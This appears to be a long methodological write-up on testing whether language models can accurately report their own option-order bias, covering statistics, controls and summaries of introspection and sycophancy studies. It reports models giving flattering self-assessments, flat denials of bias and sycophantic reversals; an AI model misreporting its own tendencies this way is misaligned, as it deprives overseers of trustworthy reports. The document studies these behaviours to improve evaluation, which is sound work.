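The usual threshold is 1.96, so with eight models even the gap between 0.40 and 0.93 isn't quite significant. The calculation is also rough with so few models, and the two correlations aren't independent because they come from the same models. A better method is to draw eight models at random from the panel many times, with repeats allowed, and recalculate both correlations on each draw. If the true correlations were 0.40 and 0.93, a panel of about 15 models would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

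The figure of 0.93 is invented, and real models may do much worse. Contreras's result for word counts gives no reason for optimism, although the models in that work never had to state a number.

### What makes the control fair

If a control is easier to report correctly for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge, a model's reports about option order can look selectively bad. The models should differ about as much on the control as on option order. In the example, the largest flip rate is more than 11 times the smallest, while the longest answers are about 3.4 times as long as the shortest, so the difference in spread doesn't obviously make the control easier.

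Average answer length is probably a more reliable measure than flip rate. If a model's answer lengths have a standard deviation of 50 words, the average over 100 answers has a standard error of 5 words, and neighboring models in the table differ by at least 20 words. A flip rate from 100 questions has a standard error of 2 to 5 percentage points, and models A and B differ by only 3. Repeating the audit with new questions could easily change some models' ranks on flip rate, but would change hardly any on length. Using more questions would reduce the noise, and comparing each correlation with its noise ceiling, the highest correlation the noise allows, would help account for what remains.

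The hardest thing to match is how much a model could have learned about itself from public text. Users and reviewers often remark that a certain model is wordy, but few mention its flip rate. A model could have learned its typical answer length from remarks about itself or its predecessor.

Answer length is an easy control partly because, unlike option-order bias, it is visible within a single answer. Contreras notes that people and their acquaintances agree most about traits that are easy to observe and carry little judgment, which may be why verbosity did better than guardedness in the 25-model study.

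A closer match would be the share of questions on which a model changes its answer when asked exactly the same question twice. An audit of option order needs this figure anyway to correct for random variation. It has the same unit as the flip rate and can't be measured from a single answer. The disadvantage is that the two rates tend to rise and fall together. Ok and colleagues found that both were lowest for GPT-6.1 Sol and highest for GPT-6 Luna, so a model that could estimate only its general uncertainty might still report both well. But if self-reports ranked the models correctly on repeated questions and incorrectly on reordered ones, the failure would be hard to attribute to anything except order.

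### Ties and identical answers

Models asked for a percentage may well give round numbers, in which case several will give the same answer. Tied models each get the average of the ranks they occupy. Rounding the eight stated flip rates to the nearest five gives 5, 0, 10, 5, 10, 5, 10 and 5. The four models at 5% occupy ranks 2 to 5, so each gets 3.5, and the three at 10% each get 7.

The squared-differences formula is exact only when there are no ties. Here it gives 0.36, but the correct value is 0.30, the Pearson correlation between the two columns of ranks. So rounding alone lowers rho from 0.40 to 0.30.

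If all eight models answer "0%", rho is undefined, because the stated ranks don't vary and the calculation divides zero by zero. The short formula still gives exactly 0.5, whatever the measured rates are, which looks like a moderately good result. Recording rho as 0 would be wrong too, because identical answers give no information about how the models rank. The answers can still be too low or too high, so the tester should report that all eight models reported no bias and understated it by 21 points on average.

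Nearly identical answers are also a problem, because rho for the whole panel can then depend on one model's reply. Suppose the stated bias is 0% for seven models and 5% for one. Rho is 0.58 if that one is model H, the most biased, and −0.58 if it is model A, the least biased.

This can easily happen with real models. Blandfort and Pawar describe "near-constant denial" on two of their tests, and all 25 of Contreras's models scored below 2 out of 5 on deference. Careful wording can reduce the problem. Contreras avoided "always" and "never" because these words lead to uniform answers, and avoided asking models to admit that they did something "unnecessarily" because they uniformly disagree. Models would probably also all answer no to "Does option order improperly sway your answers?", while asking for a number out of 100 at least leaves room for their answers to differ.

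### Panels with little variation

Rho also becomes unreliable when the models hardly differ in measured bias. For models A to D alone, whose flip rates run from 4% to 15%, rho is exactly 0, and it is also 0 for models E to H alone. The whole correlation of 0.40 comes from the difference between the two groups, because the more biased four stated 7.5% on average, compared with 5% for the less biased four.

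Noise also matters more in a narrow group. Across all eight models, the measured rates have a variance of about 213, of which about 15 is sampling error from using only 100 questions. The reliability is therefore 0.93, and the noise ceiling is about 0.96 if the stated rates are free of noise. For models A to D, the variance is 23, of which 8 is sampling error, and the ceiling drops to about 0.80.

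The models in a comparison can span a narrow range of measured bias. Of the 15 models in *PerSo*, 12 chose the first option between 45% and 58% of the time, and the other three chose the second option 60% to 65.5% of the time. A ranking of the 12 by this share would depend on small differences, though their flip rates could still differ widely. The range may be even narrower among leading models, since the two largest models that Li and colleagues tested were much less biased than a small one. *Bits or permutations?* cites a study by Tamba in which position bias was detectable only in models that answered roughly 60% to 95% of the questions correctly. Above that range, models made too few mistakes for the bias to show.

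A tester can widen the range of measured bias across models by choosing questions on which the options are close. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, models chose between two investments, listed in both orders. When one investment was plainly better, position decided none of 1,260 comparisons, so every model would tie at zero on such questions. Position decided some comparisons when a higher return came with higher risk, and more when the two options were about equally attractive. Because measured bias depends so much on difficulty, the sample questions that the models see should be as hard as those in the audit.

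### Models that are not independent

The threshold of 0.74 assumes that the eight models are independent. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so they may share their bias and their way of describing it. If one company made models A to D and another made E to H, the correlation of 0.40 would reflect a single difference between the two companies, because rho is 0 within each group.

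Adding closely related models can even make a correlation look significant without adding any information. If the tester entered each of the eight models four times, under different version names with the same figures, rho would stay at 0.40. But the significance threshold for 32 cases is only about 0.35, so the correlation would now count as significant. Counting saved checkpoints of one model as separate models raises the same problem.

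Choosing models from different companies helps, but they can still behave alike. Taubenfeld and colleagues collected one piece of advice from each of ten models from different families. Even on dilemmas that divided people evenly, on average more than 83% of the models recommended the same action.

One check is to leave out each developer in turn and see whether the result holds. When Contreras did this, no correlation of 0.20 or more between self-reports and human ratings changed sign. The verbosity trait was less robust, since the statements that defined it grouped together quite differently without OpenAI's four models. A stricter method is to average the scores of each developer's models and correlate those averages, which would have reduced Contreras's 25 cases to 17. If the eight invented models came from two companies, this would leave only two cases, and rho could only be 1 or −1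 unless there was a tie.

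## Whether the report is about the model itself

A self-report can match a model's behavior without containing any information about that model. Suppose reordering the options changes most models' answers more often on law questions than on geography questions. A model trained on text about language models could rank the two subjects correctly for itself only because it is typical. Nisbett and Wilson checked for this in people by asking observers the same questions. Studies of language models need similar controls, and Blandfort and Pawar combined several in one study.

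### Taking the model out of the question

The study covered six small and mid-size models and three leading ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). It counted each leading model twice, with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve entries. The nine behaviors did not include option-order bias. The closest was giving in to pushback, where a model also changes its answer although the question stays the same.

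1. Blandfort and Pawar took 20 questions from each of 57 MMLU subjects.
2. Whenever the model answered correctly, the user insisted that a different option was right. The share of correct answers that the model then gave up was its measured rate for that subject.
3. Separately, they described this situation and asked the model in how many of 100 such cases it would change its answer.
4. They correlated the predicted rates with the measured rates across subjects.
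5. They repeated steps 3 and 4 with more information in the prompt, or with a question about someone else.

The other eight evaluations worked similarly but covered other behaviors and used other divisions instead of subjects. Blandfort and Pawar chose their prompt settings on one part of the data and scored the rest only once, so they couldn't pick the settings that happened to give the best final result.

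They also simulated repeated measurements to estimate a noise ceiling for each of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation. They left out six combinations that were too noisy and nine in which the model never showed the behavior. The table gives the average correlations for the rest.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
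| The model, about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Average of what the other models predicted about themselves from those questions | 0.35 |
| Average of the other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

Even with the exact questions, the typical self-prediction reached only 27% of its ceiling, so noise doesn't explain these low figures. The exact questions did help, but asking a model about itself worked no better than asking it about AI agents in general (difference −0.03, 95% interval −0.10 to 0.03). Any advantage of asking about the model itself is therefore probably small. The results for pushback alone were similar (0.37 for the model itself, 0.43 for agents in general).

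The 0.35 for other models' answers, which looks like the most damaging result, comes from an uneven comparison. It sets one model's prediction against an average of many, and averaging cancels out individual errors. In a fairer one-to-one comparison with the exact questions, a model's predictions correlated 0.27 with its own behavior and 0.25 with another model's. If the predictions had drawn on knowledge of the model itself, they should have fitted its behavior clearly better than the other model's.

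The 0.04 correlation for direct self-reports also needs careful interpretation. Blandfort and Pawar assigned a correlation of zero to any model that stated the same rate for every condition, although the correlation is undefined in that case. In their development data, 72% of the answers to the direct question were exactly 0%. Part of the failure therefore came from flat denials, which give no ranking of the conditions, rather than from wrong rankings.

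### Can a question about AI in general still draw on the self?

A description that says "you answer a question and the user disagrees" might lead a model to imagine itself in the situation, even if the final question is about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar therefore rewrote the descriptions in the third person and changed only the subject of the final question. The correlations for the two subjects differed by at most 0.01, with or without the exact questions.

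Asking a model about a different model doesn't fully prevent it from using information about itself. In another check on the development data, they showed models exam questions and asked them to predict the score of a different, named model. The predictions correlated 0.21 with the named model's scores and 0.28 with the predicting model's own scores. Apparently, a model's normal reaction to a question influences its prediction, whichever model the prediction is about. If a model's own uncertainty influenced its predictions in this way, it would do equally well on both versions of the question, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it had used no information about itself. Checking whose behavior the predictions fit best avoids this problem. On the final test data, that check showed an advantage of only 0.03 for exam scores.

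After controlling for the average behavior of the other models, the correlation between predictions from the exact questions and the model's own behavior was still 0.12, and 0.21 for pushback. Some of that may be self-knowledge, but it may also come from reading the questions well in a way that the other models' average misses.

### How much there is to know

A model can show knowledge of itself only where models differ. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of a behavior is specific to one model as

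model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the noise ceiling. The share was about 0.04 for exam accuracy, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. It was about 0.97 for breaking an airline's rules when a customer demanded it. A failed self-prediction is thus almost uninformative for exam accuracy and potentially very informative for rule-breaking. Unfortunately, the models saw only the opening of each airline conversation, so their weak predictions there (0.11) may partly show how hard it is to foresee a long exchange.

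Researchers should do the same calculation before testing whether a model can report which questions it flips on. If a model's flips correlate 0.60 with the average flips of other models, and the noise ceiling is 0.80, the model-specific share is 1 − (0.60/0.80)² = 0.44. If that share were near zero, a report about models in general would be as good as a perfect report about the model itself.

### A flattering shift

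Asking models about themselves changed the size of their predictions. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower than those they predicted for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they were given the exact questions. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, models given only a description predicted a rate for themselves that was 7 points higher than for agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the results, so it is less secure than their main findings, but a general habit of giving low numbers would not easily explain the reversal for accuracy.

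The shift suggests a simple check for option order, which is to ask models about a typical model as well as about themselves. In the earlier comparison, the eight invented models' self-reported flip rates averaged 6.25%, while their measured rates averaged 21%. Suppose their estimates for a typical model averaged 18%. If the eight are typical as a group, they can't all be less biased than a typical model. The question about a typical model would then give a much better estimate of the size of the bias, although it wouldn't show which of the eight was most biased.

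### Models that learned to predict themselves

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, reached a more positive conclusion with a different kind of question, which asked about one hypothetical answer at a time. For example, a model had to imagine continuing the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" with another country and give the second character of its answer, without writing out the country first. If it would have answered "Togo", the correct reply was "o".

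Before fine-tuning, the models' predictions were about as accurate as always guessing the most common reply. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned one model on about 30,000 examples of its own behavior and a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behavior. Both models then predicted the first model's behavior on kinds of task that neither had seen in fine-tuning.

Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the result can't simply mean that one of them is better at prediction. More examples didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%.

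Binder and colleagues also changed the behavior that GPT-4o had learned to predict by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any further questions about itself. On new prompts where this training had changed its behavior, GPT-4o's predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7%. If the model had only memorized facts about its old behavior, its predictions should have matched that behavior more often than the new one.

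One of their tasks was close to predicting the effect of option order. They showed the model an MMLU question and asked whether its answer would have been one of two options, such as A or C. Where the retraining had changed the correct reply, GPT-4o was right about its new behavior in 66.4% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. But a model can get this right by working out which option it would choose in a single order, whereas predicting a flip requires it to compare its answers in two orders.

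A better analogue is whether a model would change its answer after the user asks, "Are you sure?" The advantage in predicting one's own behavior disappeared on this task. After training, Llama predicted its own changes with 74.5% accuracy and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%, both above the 50% from guessing the most common reply. Binder and colleagues also found no such advantage for answers influenced by a hint.

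### A comparison with near-identical models

Llama may predict Llama better than GPT-4o does simply because any model resembles itself more than it resembles another. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) accounted for this in their test in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They used 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, without extra training. Some of the models differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

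Their first experiment tested grammar, using pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". They calculated how much more probable one sentence was than the other under each model. They also asked each model about the sentences, for example which was better English. When a prompt listed both sentences, they averaged the results over both orders to cancel position bias. They then correlated each model's replies with the probabilities from every model, including its own.

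If a model could consult its own probabilities, its replies should match those probabilities better than a twin model's. Song and colleagues found no such advantage once they controlled for how similar the two models' probabilities were. They got the same result in a second experiment on choosing the next word, even with nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where the models couldn't agree merely because they all knew the right answer.

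This test is demanding because most of what a model could report about itself is also true of its twin, so an advantage can only appear where the two differ. In the grammar experiment, replies also correlated weakly with probabilities (at most 0.25 even within a model), which left little room to detect a small advantage. The result shows that beating a dissimilar model is weak evidence that a model has access to its own states, but it doesn't prove that these models lack such access.

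### Why the results differ

The three studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they trained the models differently, asked about different things and compared the models with different outsiders.

| Study | Extra training in self-prediction | What the model reported | Outside comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Yes | A feature of one answer | A different model trained on the same behavior |
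| Song and colleagues | No | Which sentence or word is better | Models of varying similarity, including twins |
| Blandfort and Pawar | No, in the main study | A rate over many situations | Other models, and questions about AI in general |

Training is part of the explanation, since Binder and colleagues found little self-prediction without it. The kind of report also seems to matter. Blandfort and Pawar repeated this style of training on four models and tested both their reports about single answers and their general self-reports. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the average correlation between its general self-reports and its behavior rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. The other three models also improved on single answers and barely changed on general reports.

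Blandfort and Pawar's hypothesized explanation is that when a model reads a question, it already computes much of what determines its answer, so training only has to connect that information to the self-report. But the model doesn't compute a rate over hundreds of questions when it processes a single prompt. If this is right, a model might learn to predict its answer to a question with the options in a given order and still be unable to report its flip rate.

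The objection about similarity applies to the comparison between Llama and GPT-4o. It is weaker against the retraining experiment, because the old and new versions of GPT-4o were closely related and the predictions still changed with the behavior. Neither result is much help with option order, because the model had no advantage at predicting itself in the "Are you sure?" test, where it had to predict a change in its own answer.

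### The same controls for option order

General knowledge about AI is less of a problem in a comparison across models than in Blandfort and Pawar's design. They correlated rates within one model, which can score well by accurately describing the typical assistant. If eight models all describe the typical model, their answers will be nearly the same and will rank the eight correctly only by luck.

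A model could still rank itself using public information, for example that it is small and that small models tend to be more biased. To check this, a tester can give an outside model the names of the eight models and the same sample questions, and ask it to estimate each flip rate. If the outside model's estimates also reach a rank correlation of 0.40, the self-reports need not contain any information available only to the models that gave them. Blandfort and Pawar tried something similar with exam accuracy by asking six models about themselves and one another by name. A model's predictions about itself correlated 0.16 with its results across subjects, and the other models' predictions about it correlated 0.15.

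To test whether models know which questions they flip on, the tester has every model predict its own flips on the same questions, then compares each model's predictions with every model's measured flips. Here are invented correlations for three models.

| Predictions by | Flips of model P | Flips of model Q | Flips of model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Model Q | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
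| Model R | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.41 |

Each model predicts its own flips better than the other two models do, but the average correlations are close, at 0.41 for self-predictions and 0.37 for predictions by the other models. About nine-tenths of the apparent self-knowledge would therefore remain if another model had answered, so the 0.41 alone doesn't show that the models know much about their own order bias. The tester would need many questions to show that the remaining 0.04 isn't noise.

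### Flips and difficulty

If one model's predictions fit another model's flips, the most likely reason is that the same questions are hard for both. Flips are more common when a model is unsure, so a model can predict many of its own flips from a question's difficulty alone, without using any information about option order.

A partial correlation estimates how strongly two things are related when a third is held fixed. Suppose a tester asks a model how likely it is to flip on each of 200 questions, and measures how often it actually flips and how difficult each question is. The correlations are as follows.

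- The report correlates 0.40 with the flips.
- The report correlates 0.70 with difficulty.
- Difficulty correlates 0.55 with the flips.

A report that tracked nothing but difficulty would be expected to correlate 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.385 with the flips, which is almost the whole of the observed 0.40. The partial correlation removes this part and rescales the remainder:

partial correlation = (0.40 − 0.70 × 0.55) / √[(1 − 0.70²) × (1 − 0.55²)] = 0.015 / 0.596 ≈ 0.03

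With 200 questions, the 95% interval for the partial correlation is about −0.11 to 0.16, so there is no evidence that the model's report reflected anything beyond how hard the questions were. If the report had correlated only 0.30 with difficulty, the partial correlation would have been 0.29, and difficulty could not have explained the match.

The result depends on how the tester measures difficulty. The tester could use the share of other models that get the question wrong. Holding this share fixed removes what an outsider could know, but leaves in any uncertainty specific to the model. The tester could instead use the gap between the model's own probabilities for its two leading answers. Holding this gap fixed removes the model's own uncertainty too, so what remains is closer to knowledge about order itself. A model might pass with the first measure and fail with the second, in which case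 it would have information about its own uncertainty but not about its option-order bias.

Controlling for a noisy measure of difficulty removes too little of difficulty's effect. Suppose a report tracks only difficulty, so that its correlation with the flips is 0.385 (0.70 × 0.55). With a perfect measure of difficulty, the partial correlation between the report and the flips is zero. If the measure has a reliability of 0.64, both of its correlations shrink by a fifth, from 0.70 to 0.56 and from 0.55 to 0.44. The partial correlation is then 0.19, which a tester could easily mistake for self-knowledge.

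The tester can also check this without measuring difficulty, by asking every question twice with the options in the same order. Some answers will differ between the two runs. If the model's report predicts these differences as well as it predicts the answer changes caused by reordering the options, the report probably reflects general uncertainty.

Judging a question's difficulty is less helpful to a model when it is asked which option it would switch to. It may infer from the difficulty that its choice between the coat pocket and hand luggage is unstable, but not which it will choose when the list starts with the coat pocket. For that, it has to know whether it favors options near the top or the bottom of the list. It could still guess this from published findings about other models, so the tester should also ask what a typical model would do and include models with opposite order biases.

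## Comparing checkpoints before and after the bias changes

A model's order bias can change during training, so a tester can compare checkpoints (versions saved at different points in training) instead of searching for models with opposite biases. If the measured bias doubles from one checkpoint to the next and later falls, the bias the model reports should rise and fall too if its reports are accurate. A stock answer, such as "order affects about 5% of my choices", would stay the same, even if it happened to be right for one checkpoint.

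Comparing checkpoints also makes public information much less useful for estimating the bias. The checkpoints share a name, a size and a developer, and everything written about the model applies equally to all of them, so an outside observer who knew only this would give the same estimate for each. If a model's reports change in the right direction, something that changed during training must have affected them.

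### Behavior that changes during training

Further training can change option-order bias. In Khan and L's experiment, it cut the flip rate of the small model Laya by more than half, even without shuffled options. However, no published study appears to have tracked option-order bias through the training of a large chat model. The most detailed evidence on when such tendencies change concerns sycophancy, or giving in to a user's opinion.

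Developers usually train a chat model in stages. They first pretrain it on a large amount of text, then use supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Many models then go through preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good results.

In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints from the training of 30 open models. They showed each checkpoint a short account, such as one about someone who baked peanut cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They then inserted a verdict, "wrong" or "acceptable", as if the model had already given it. The user either stated the opposite opinion or made a neutral remark, and the model then gave its own verdict.

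At the end of the first stage of pretraining, the opposite opinion made OLMo-3 7B reverse the verdict 24 percentage points more often than the neutral remark did. The next stage added data containing instructions, and 2,000 steps into it the difference had grown to 59 points. Later training changed the difference by roughly 15 points or less, lowering it in the Instruct version and raising it in the Think version, which reasons at length.

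These figures don't show how option-order bias developed, because Huang and Cai listed the two verdicts in both orders and averaged the results. But they kept the results for each order, so their data could show how much order mattered at each checkpoint.

A preference between listed options can also appear suddenly. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found that OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct began to favor harmless options during preference optimization. A related Think model went through the same stages but never developed this preference, perhaps because its preference data ranked reasoning instead of chat responses. Testers therefore need to measure a bias at every checkpoint, since they can't assume it changes at a particular stage.

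Comparing ordinary training stages is also a poor way to find out what changed a model's report. Huang and Cai note that the data, the training objective and the length of training change together. Each stage inherits the effects of the one before, which is why *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares several training routes with the stages in different orders. Results are easier to interpret when researchers deliberately change one tendency and then ask the model about it.

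### Reporting preferences learned from choices

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, preferences that common sense couldn't predict. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos. The options always differed in the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight w between −100 and 100. Macbeth chose the condo with the higher score:

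score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Here each a is the condo's value on that attribute, rescaled to make the attributes comparable. The researchers trained both models on 50 choices per decision-maker, 5,000 in total. The weights never appeared in the training data.

To check what the models had learned, Plunkett and colleagues had them make 50 new choices for each decision-maker and estimated the weights behind those choices. The estimates correlated 0.84 (GPT-4o) and 0.87 (GPT-4o-mini) with the intended weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute, without letting them state a choice. The table shows how well these reports correlated with the weights estimated from the trained models' choices.

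| Source of the report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Model before it learned the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model after it learned the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Same model after further training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that a sensible guess about what people want in a condo was almost useless. The models' reports became much more accurate after the models learned the preferences, even though the training examples contained only choices.

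For the last row, the researchers showed the models correct reports for 50 of the decision-makers and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two groups. The models therefore couldn't have memorized the answers. This training also improved their reports about preferences they had without any fine-tuning.

Even so, a correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights. Measurement error may explain some of the rest, since 50 choices give only a rough estimate of five weights. The reports were also about named characters, and a model may have learned to associate "Macbeth" with high ceilings. A model's preference for the first option affects questions on every subject, so no name would cue a report of it.

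### When the choices change before the reports

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau repeated the preference training on open Qwen3 models and tested them throughout. Their largest model, Qwen3-32B, learned the choices long before it could report them.

| Checkpoint | Correlation of choices with intended weights | Correlation of reports with choices |
|---|---|---|
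| 1000 | 0.82 | about 0.25 |
| 3000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model had no training in reporting its preferences. Testing it only at checkpoint 1000 would have suggested that it could hardly describe them, but this was no longer true 2,000 steps later.

Before the preference training, every model's reports except the smallest's matched its choices better than chance. The researchers suspect that common sense shaped both the reports and the choices. Training on random preferences seems to have removed this agreement, and only the 32B model began to regain it. The smaller models also learned to make the right choices, but the 4B and 8B models' reports ended up negatively correlated with those choices. If one of these two models learned to prefer the first option, its report might change in the wrong direction. The researchers have no firm explanation for this.

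The delay may not be general. Gemma-4, a Google model, didn't show it. Its reports either improved together with its choices or stayed poor, and only some runs of the 31B version did well on both reports and choices. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, its reports didn't collapse early in training, but the researchers tested this in only one run. They also chose their main settings from 15 candidates partly because the reports were accurate after 2,000 steps, so 0.83 is achievable but may be better than a typical result.

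Where a preference is stored in the model seems to affect whether the model can report it accurately. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and the researchers removed the effects of training from these layers a few at a time. The checkpoint with accurate reports depended on layers five or six places earlier than the checkpoint with inaccurate ones. Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, couldn't report its preferences when the researchers trained every layer, but did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Training only later layers didn't help. The researchers suggest that the parts of the model that put a preference into words can use it only if it is stored early enough.

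They also compared the trained components that mattered for choosing an answer with those that mattered for reporting the bias. On a similarity measure where 1 means the same pattern, the average was 0.34 in 32 models that reported their bias accurately and 0.08 in 32 that did not. So two models could have the same preference for the first option, but only one might be able to report it.

### Explanations that follow current behavior

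A model trained to explain itself might just memorize the explanations. *Introspective Coupling* tests this by keeping the training explanations fixed while the model's behavior changes. In one task, the main model, Qwen3-8B, answered exam questions that came with a hint and was asked how its answer would change without the hint. The correct replies came from its behavior before training.

The model was also trained to keep giving its original answers to the exam questions, but some answers changed anyway, so the old explanations for those questions could now be wrong. When the old and new behavior called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behavior 79% of the time, even though it had been trained only on explanations of the old behavior. The figure was 82% for judgments of people's conduct in stories and 63% for whether a refusal depended on the user's stated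 role.

To test whether the new behavior was just easier to explain, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on the changed model's behavior and explanations. The copy explained the changed model's behavior correctly in 78.5% of cases, compared with about 88% for the changed model itself.

The model's explanations also reflected behavior it learned from other data. In one test, the researchers added nonsense questions with fixed answers to the training data, without explanations. In 90.5% of cases, the model still correctly said how its answers to these questions would change without a hint. In another test, they added empathetic conversations, which make models more sycophantic, and the explanations changed along with the behavior.

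The model's explanations matched its new behavior only under certain conditions. When the researchers didn't train the model to keep its original answers, its behavior changed more, and its explanations matched the old behavior better than the new. The researchers also replaced some of the training explanations with random wrong ones. The model's explanations matched its new behavior when at least 70% of the training explanations did, but matched neither the old behavior nor the new when 60% or less did.

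That threshold doesn't always hold. When Qwen was trained on explanations from Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with Qwen's own on only 53% of questions, it still explained its own behavior best, though its accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Perhaps another model's consistent mistakes do less harm than random ones. According to the conference abstract of *Introspective Coupling*, the effect occurs "only when" the training explanations stay close to the model's behavior. The full paper states this more cautiously, because a test with different learning rates produced evidence against it.

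Without explanation training, the model got only 14% to 18% of explanations right, even with examples in the prompt. These results therefore show what a model can learn to report, but are weak evidence of what an ordinary model would report if asked. Each model also learned to explain only one kind of influence.

The training also needs varied behavior. If a model nearly always gives the same answer with and without the hint, it can learn to say "no change" every time and almost always be right. Training a model to report option-order bias would have the same problem if reordering the options changed its answer on only 4% of questions.

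### A test for option-order bias

Nobody seems to have run this kind of test on option-order bias, but it would be fairly simple. The tester would train a model to prefer the first option, then train that preference out, and ask the model about it at each checkpoint.

1. Choose a model that already follows instructions. Measure its flip rate and the share of its answers in each position, then ask in new conversations how often reordering changes its answers.
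2. Fine-tune it on several thousand questions with closely matched options, where the example answer is usually the first one. The examples should contain only choices and never mention order.
3. Measure the bias again on new questions.
4. Ask for the stated bias again, with the same wording and in new conversations.
5. Continue training on similar examples with the answers spread evenly over the positions, then repeat steps 3 and 4.

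Khan and L note that a model can learn a position preference whenever correct answers are more common in some positions than in others. The labels in the training examples should vary, or the model may learn to prefer the label "A" instead of the first position.

In step 3, a higher flip rate alone doesn't show that training created a preference for the first option, because the rate would also rise if training had only made the model less certain. Suppose the flip rate reaches 24% on four-option questions, and the model picks the first position in 60% of its answers to the questions that flip. The first position then receives 0.76 × 25% + 0.24 × 60% = 33.4% of all answers. If its share stayed at 25% while the flip rate rose, training would have failed to create the preference.

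The question in step 4 has to ask for a number. If the model chose its reply from a list, its new preference for first options could change which reply it chose. The report might then seem to follow the bias without containing any information about it.

A second copy of the original model should get the same amount of training on the same questions, but with the correct answers spread evenly across positions from the start, because further training can reduce the flip rate by itself, as it did for Laya. If both copies' reports change in the same way, the first-option preference didn't cause the change. A third copy could be trained to prefer the last option. The tester could then ask all three copies which position they favor, and published findings about the original model wouldn't help them give different answers.

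Because of the delay in Qwen3-32B, the tester should also save several checkpoints after the bias has changed. An inaccurate report at the first one may only mean that the checkpoint was saved too early.

Two checkpoints can have the same overall flip rate but flip on different questions. Huang and Cai found that models trained from the same base gave in to users on different questions. The user's opinion raised the probability of reversing the peanut verdict from 12% to 94% in one model, and from 49% to 60% in another. A tester could therefore pick questions on which order changed the answer at only one of two checkpoints, and ask both checkpoints about each one. These questions correspond to the cases in *Introspective Coupling* where old and new explanations disagree.

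### Three flip rates and two sets of reports

Suppose the test produces these flip rates, and two different models give these reports. All the figures are invented.

| | Before training | Preference trained in | Preference trained out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured flip rate, both models | 12% | 24% | 9% |
| Stated flip rate, model X | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Stated flip rate, model Y | 5% | 9% | 4% |

Model X gives the same answer at every checkpoint. That answer is most accurate at the last checkpoint, but only because the measured rate has moved toward it. Rank correlation is undefined here because every report is the same.

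Model Y's reports are in the right order, so their rank correlation with the measured rates is 1. They are still poorly calibrated, averaging 6% when the measured average is 15%. But each change in the report is a third of the measured change. The report rises by 4 points when the measured rate rises by 12, and falls by 5 when the measured rate falls by 15. A tester who knew this could use model Y's reports to notice when further training had made the bias worse.

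However, the reports from three checkpoints can fall in the right order by luck. Three different reports have six possible orders, and only one is right, so a random order would be right one time in six. With four checkpoints the chance is one in 24, and with five it is one in 120. The tester could get a fourth checkpoint by training the preference back in.

A model's way of answering can drift steadily as training continues, so reports from neighboring checkpoints may not be in random order. The preference is trained out again because a steady drift could produce reports of 4%, 5% and 9%, or the reverse, but not a rise followed by a fall.

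The differences also have to be larger than the noise. With 1,000 questions per checkpoint, the gap between 12% and 9% has a standard error of about 1.4 points and is just large enough to distinguish from noise. With 100 questions, the standard error is about 4.3 points, and the tester can't tell which of the two rates is higher. The tester can then check only whether the reported bias is highest at the middle checkpoint, which happens by chance one time in three.

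The tester also needs to repeat each question enough times. If model Y's answers to the same question typically vary by 2 percentage points, the tester needs about 31 answers per checkpoint to distinguish an average of 5% from one of 4%.

### Checkpoints that can't answer the question

Comparing the public checkpoints of a model such as OLMo-3 is difficult if the comparison starts with the base model produced by pretraining, because a base model only continues text. Asked how often option order affects it, it might respond with another question. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* always begins with supervised fine-tuning because this stage teaches the model to give an option number where the answer belongs. If a base model gives no usable number, the tester should record the report as missing rather than as zero, which would look like a denial of bias.

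Huang and Cai dealt with this by asking every checkpoint questions with known answers and marking the checkpoints that failed. They also used plain "User" and "Assistant" lines, which base models can follow, because early checkpoints failed the check in the usual chat format. A similar check for self-reports would describe a model that changed its answer on 30 of 100 questions and ask for that model's flip rate. If a checkpoint can't answer "30%", its report of its own flip rate is uninformative.

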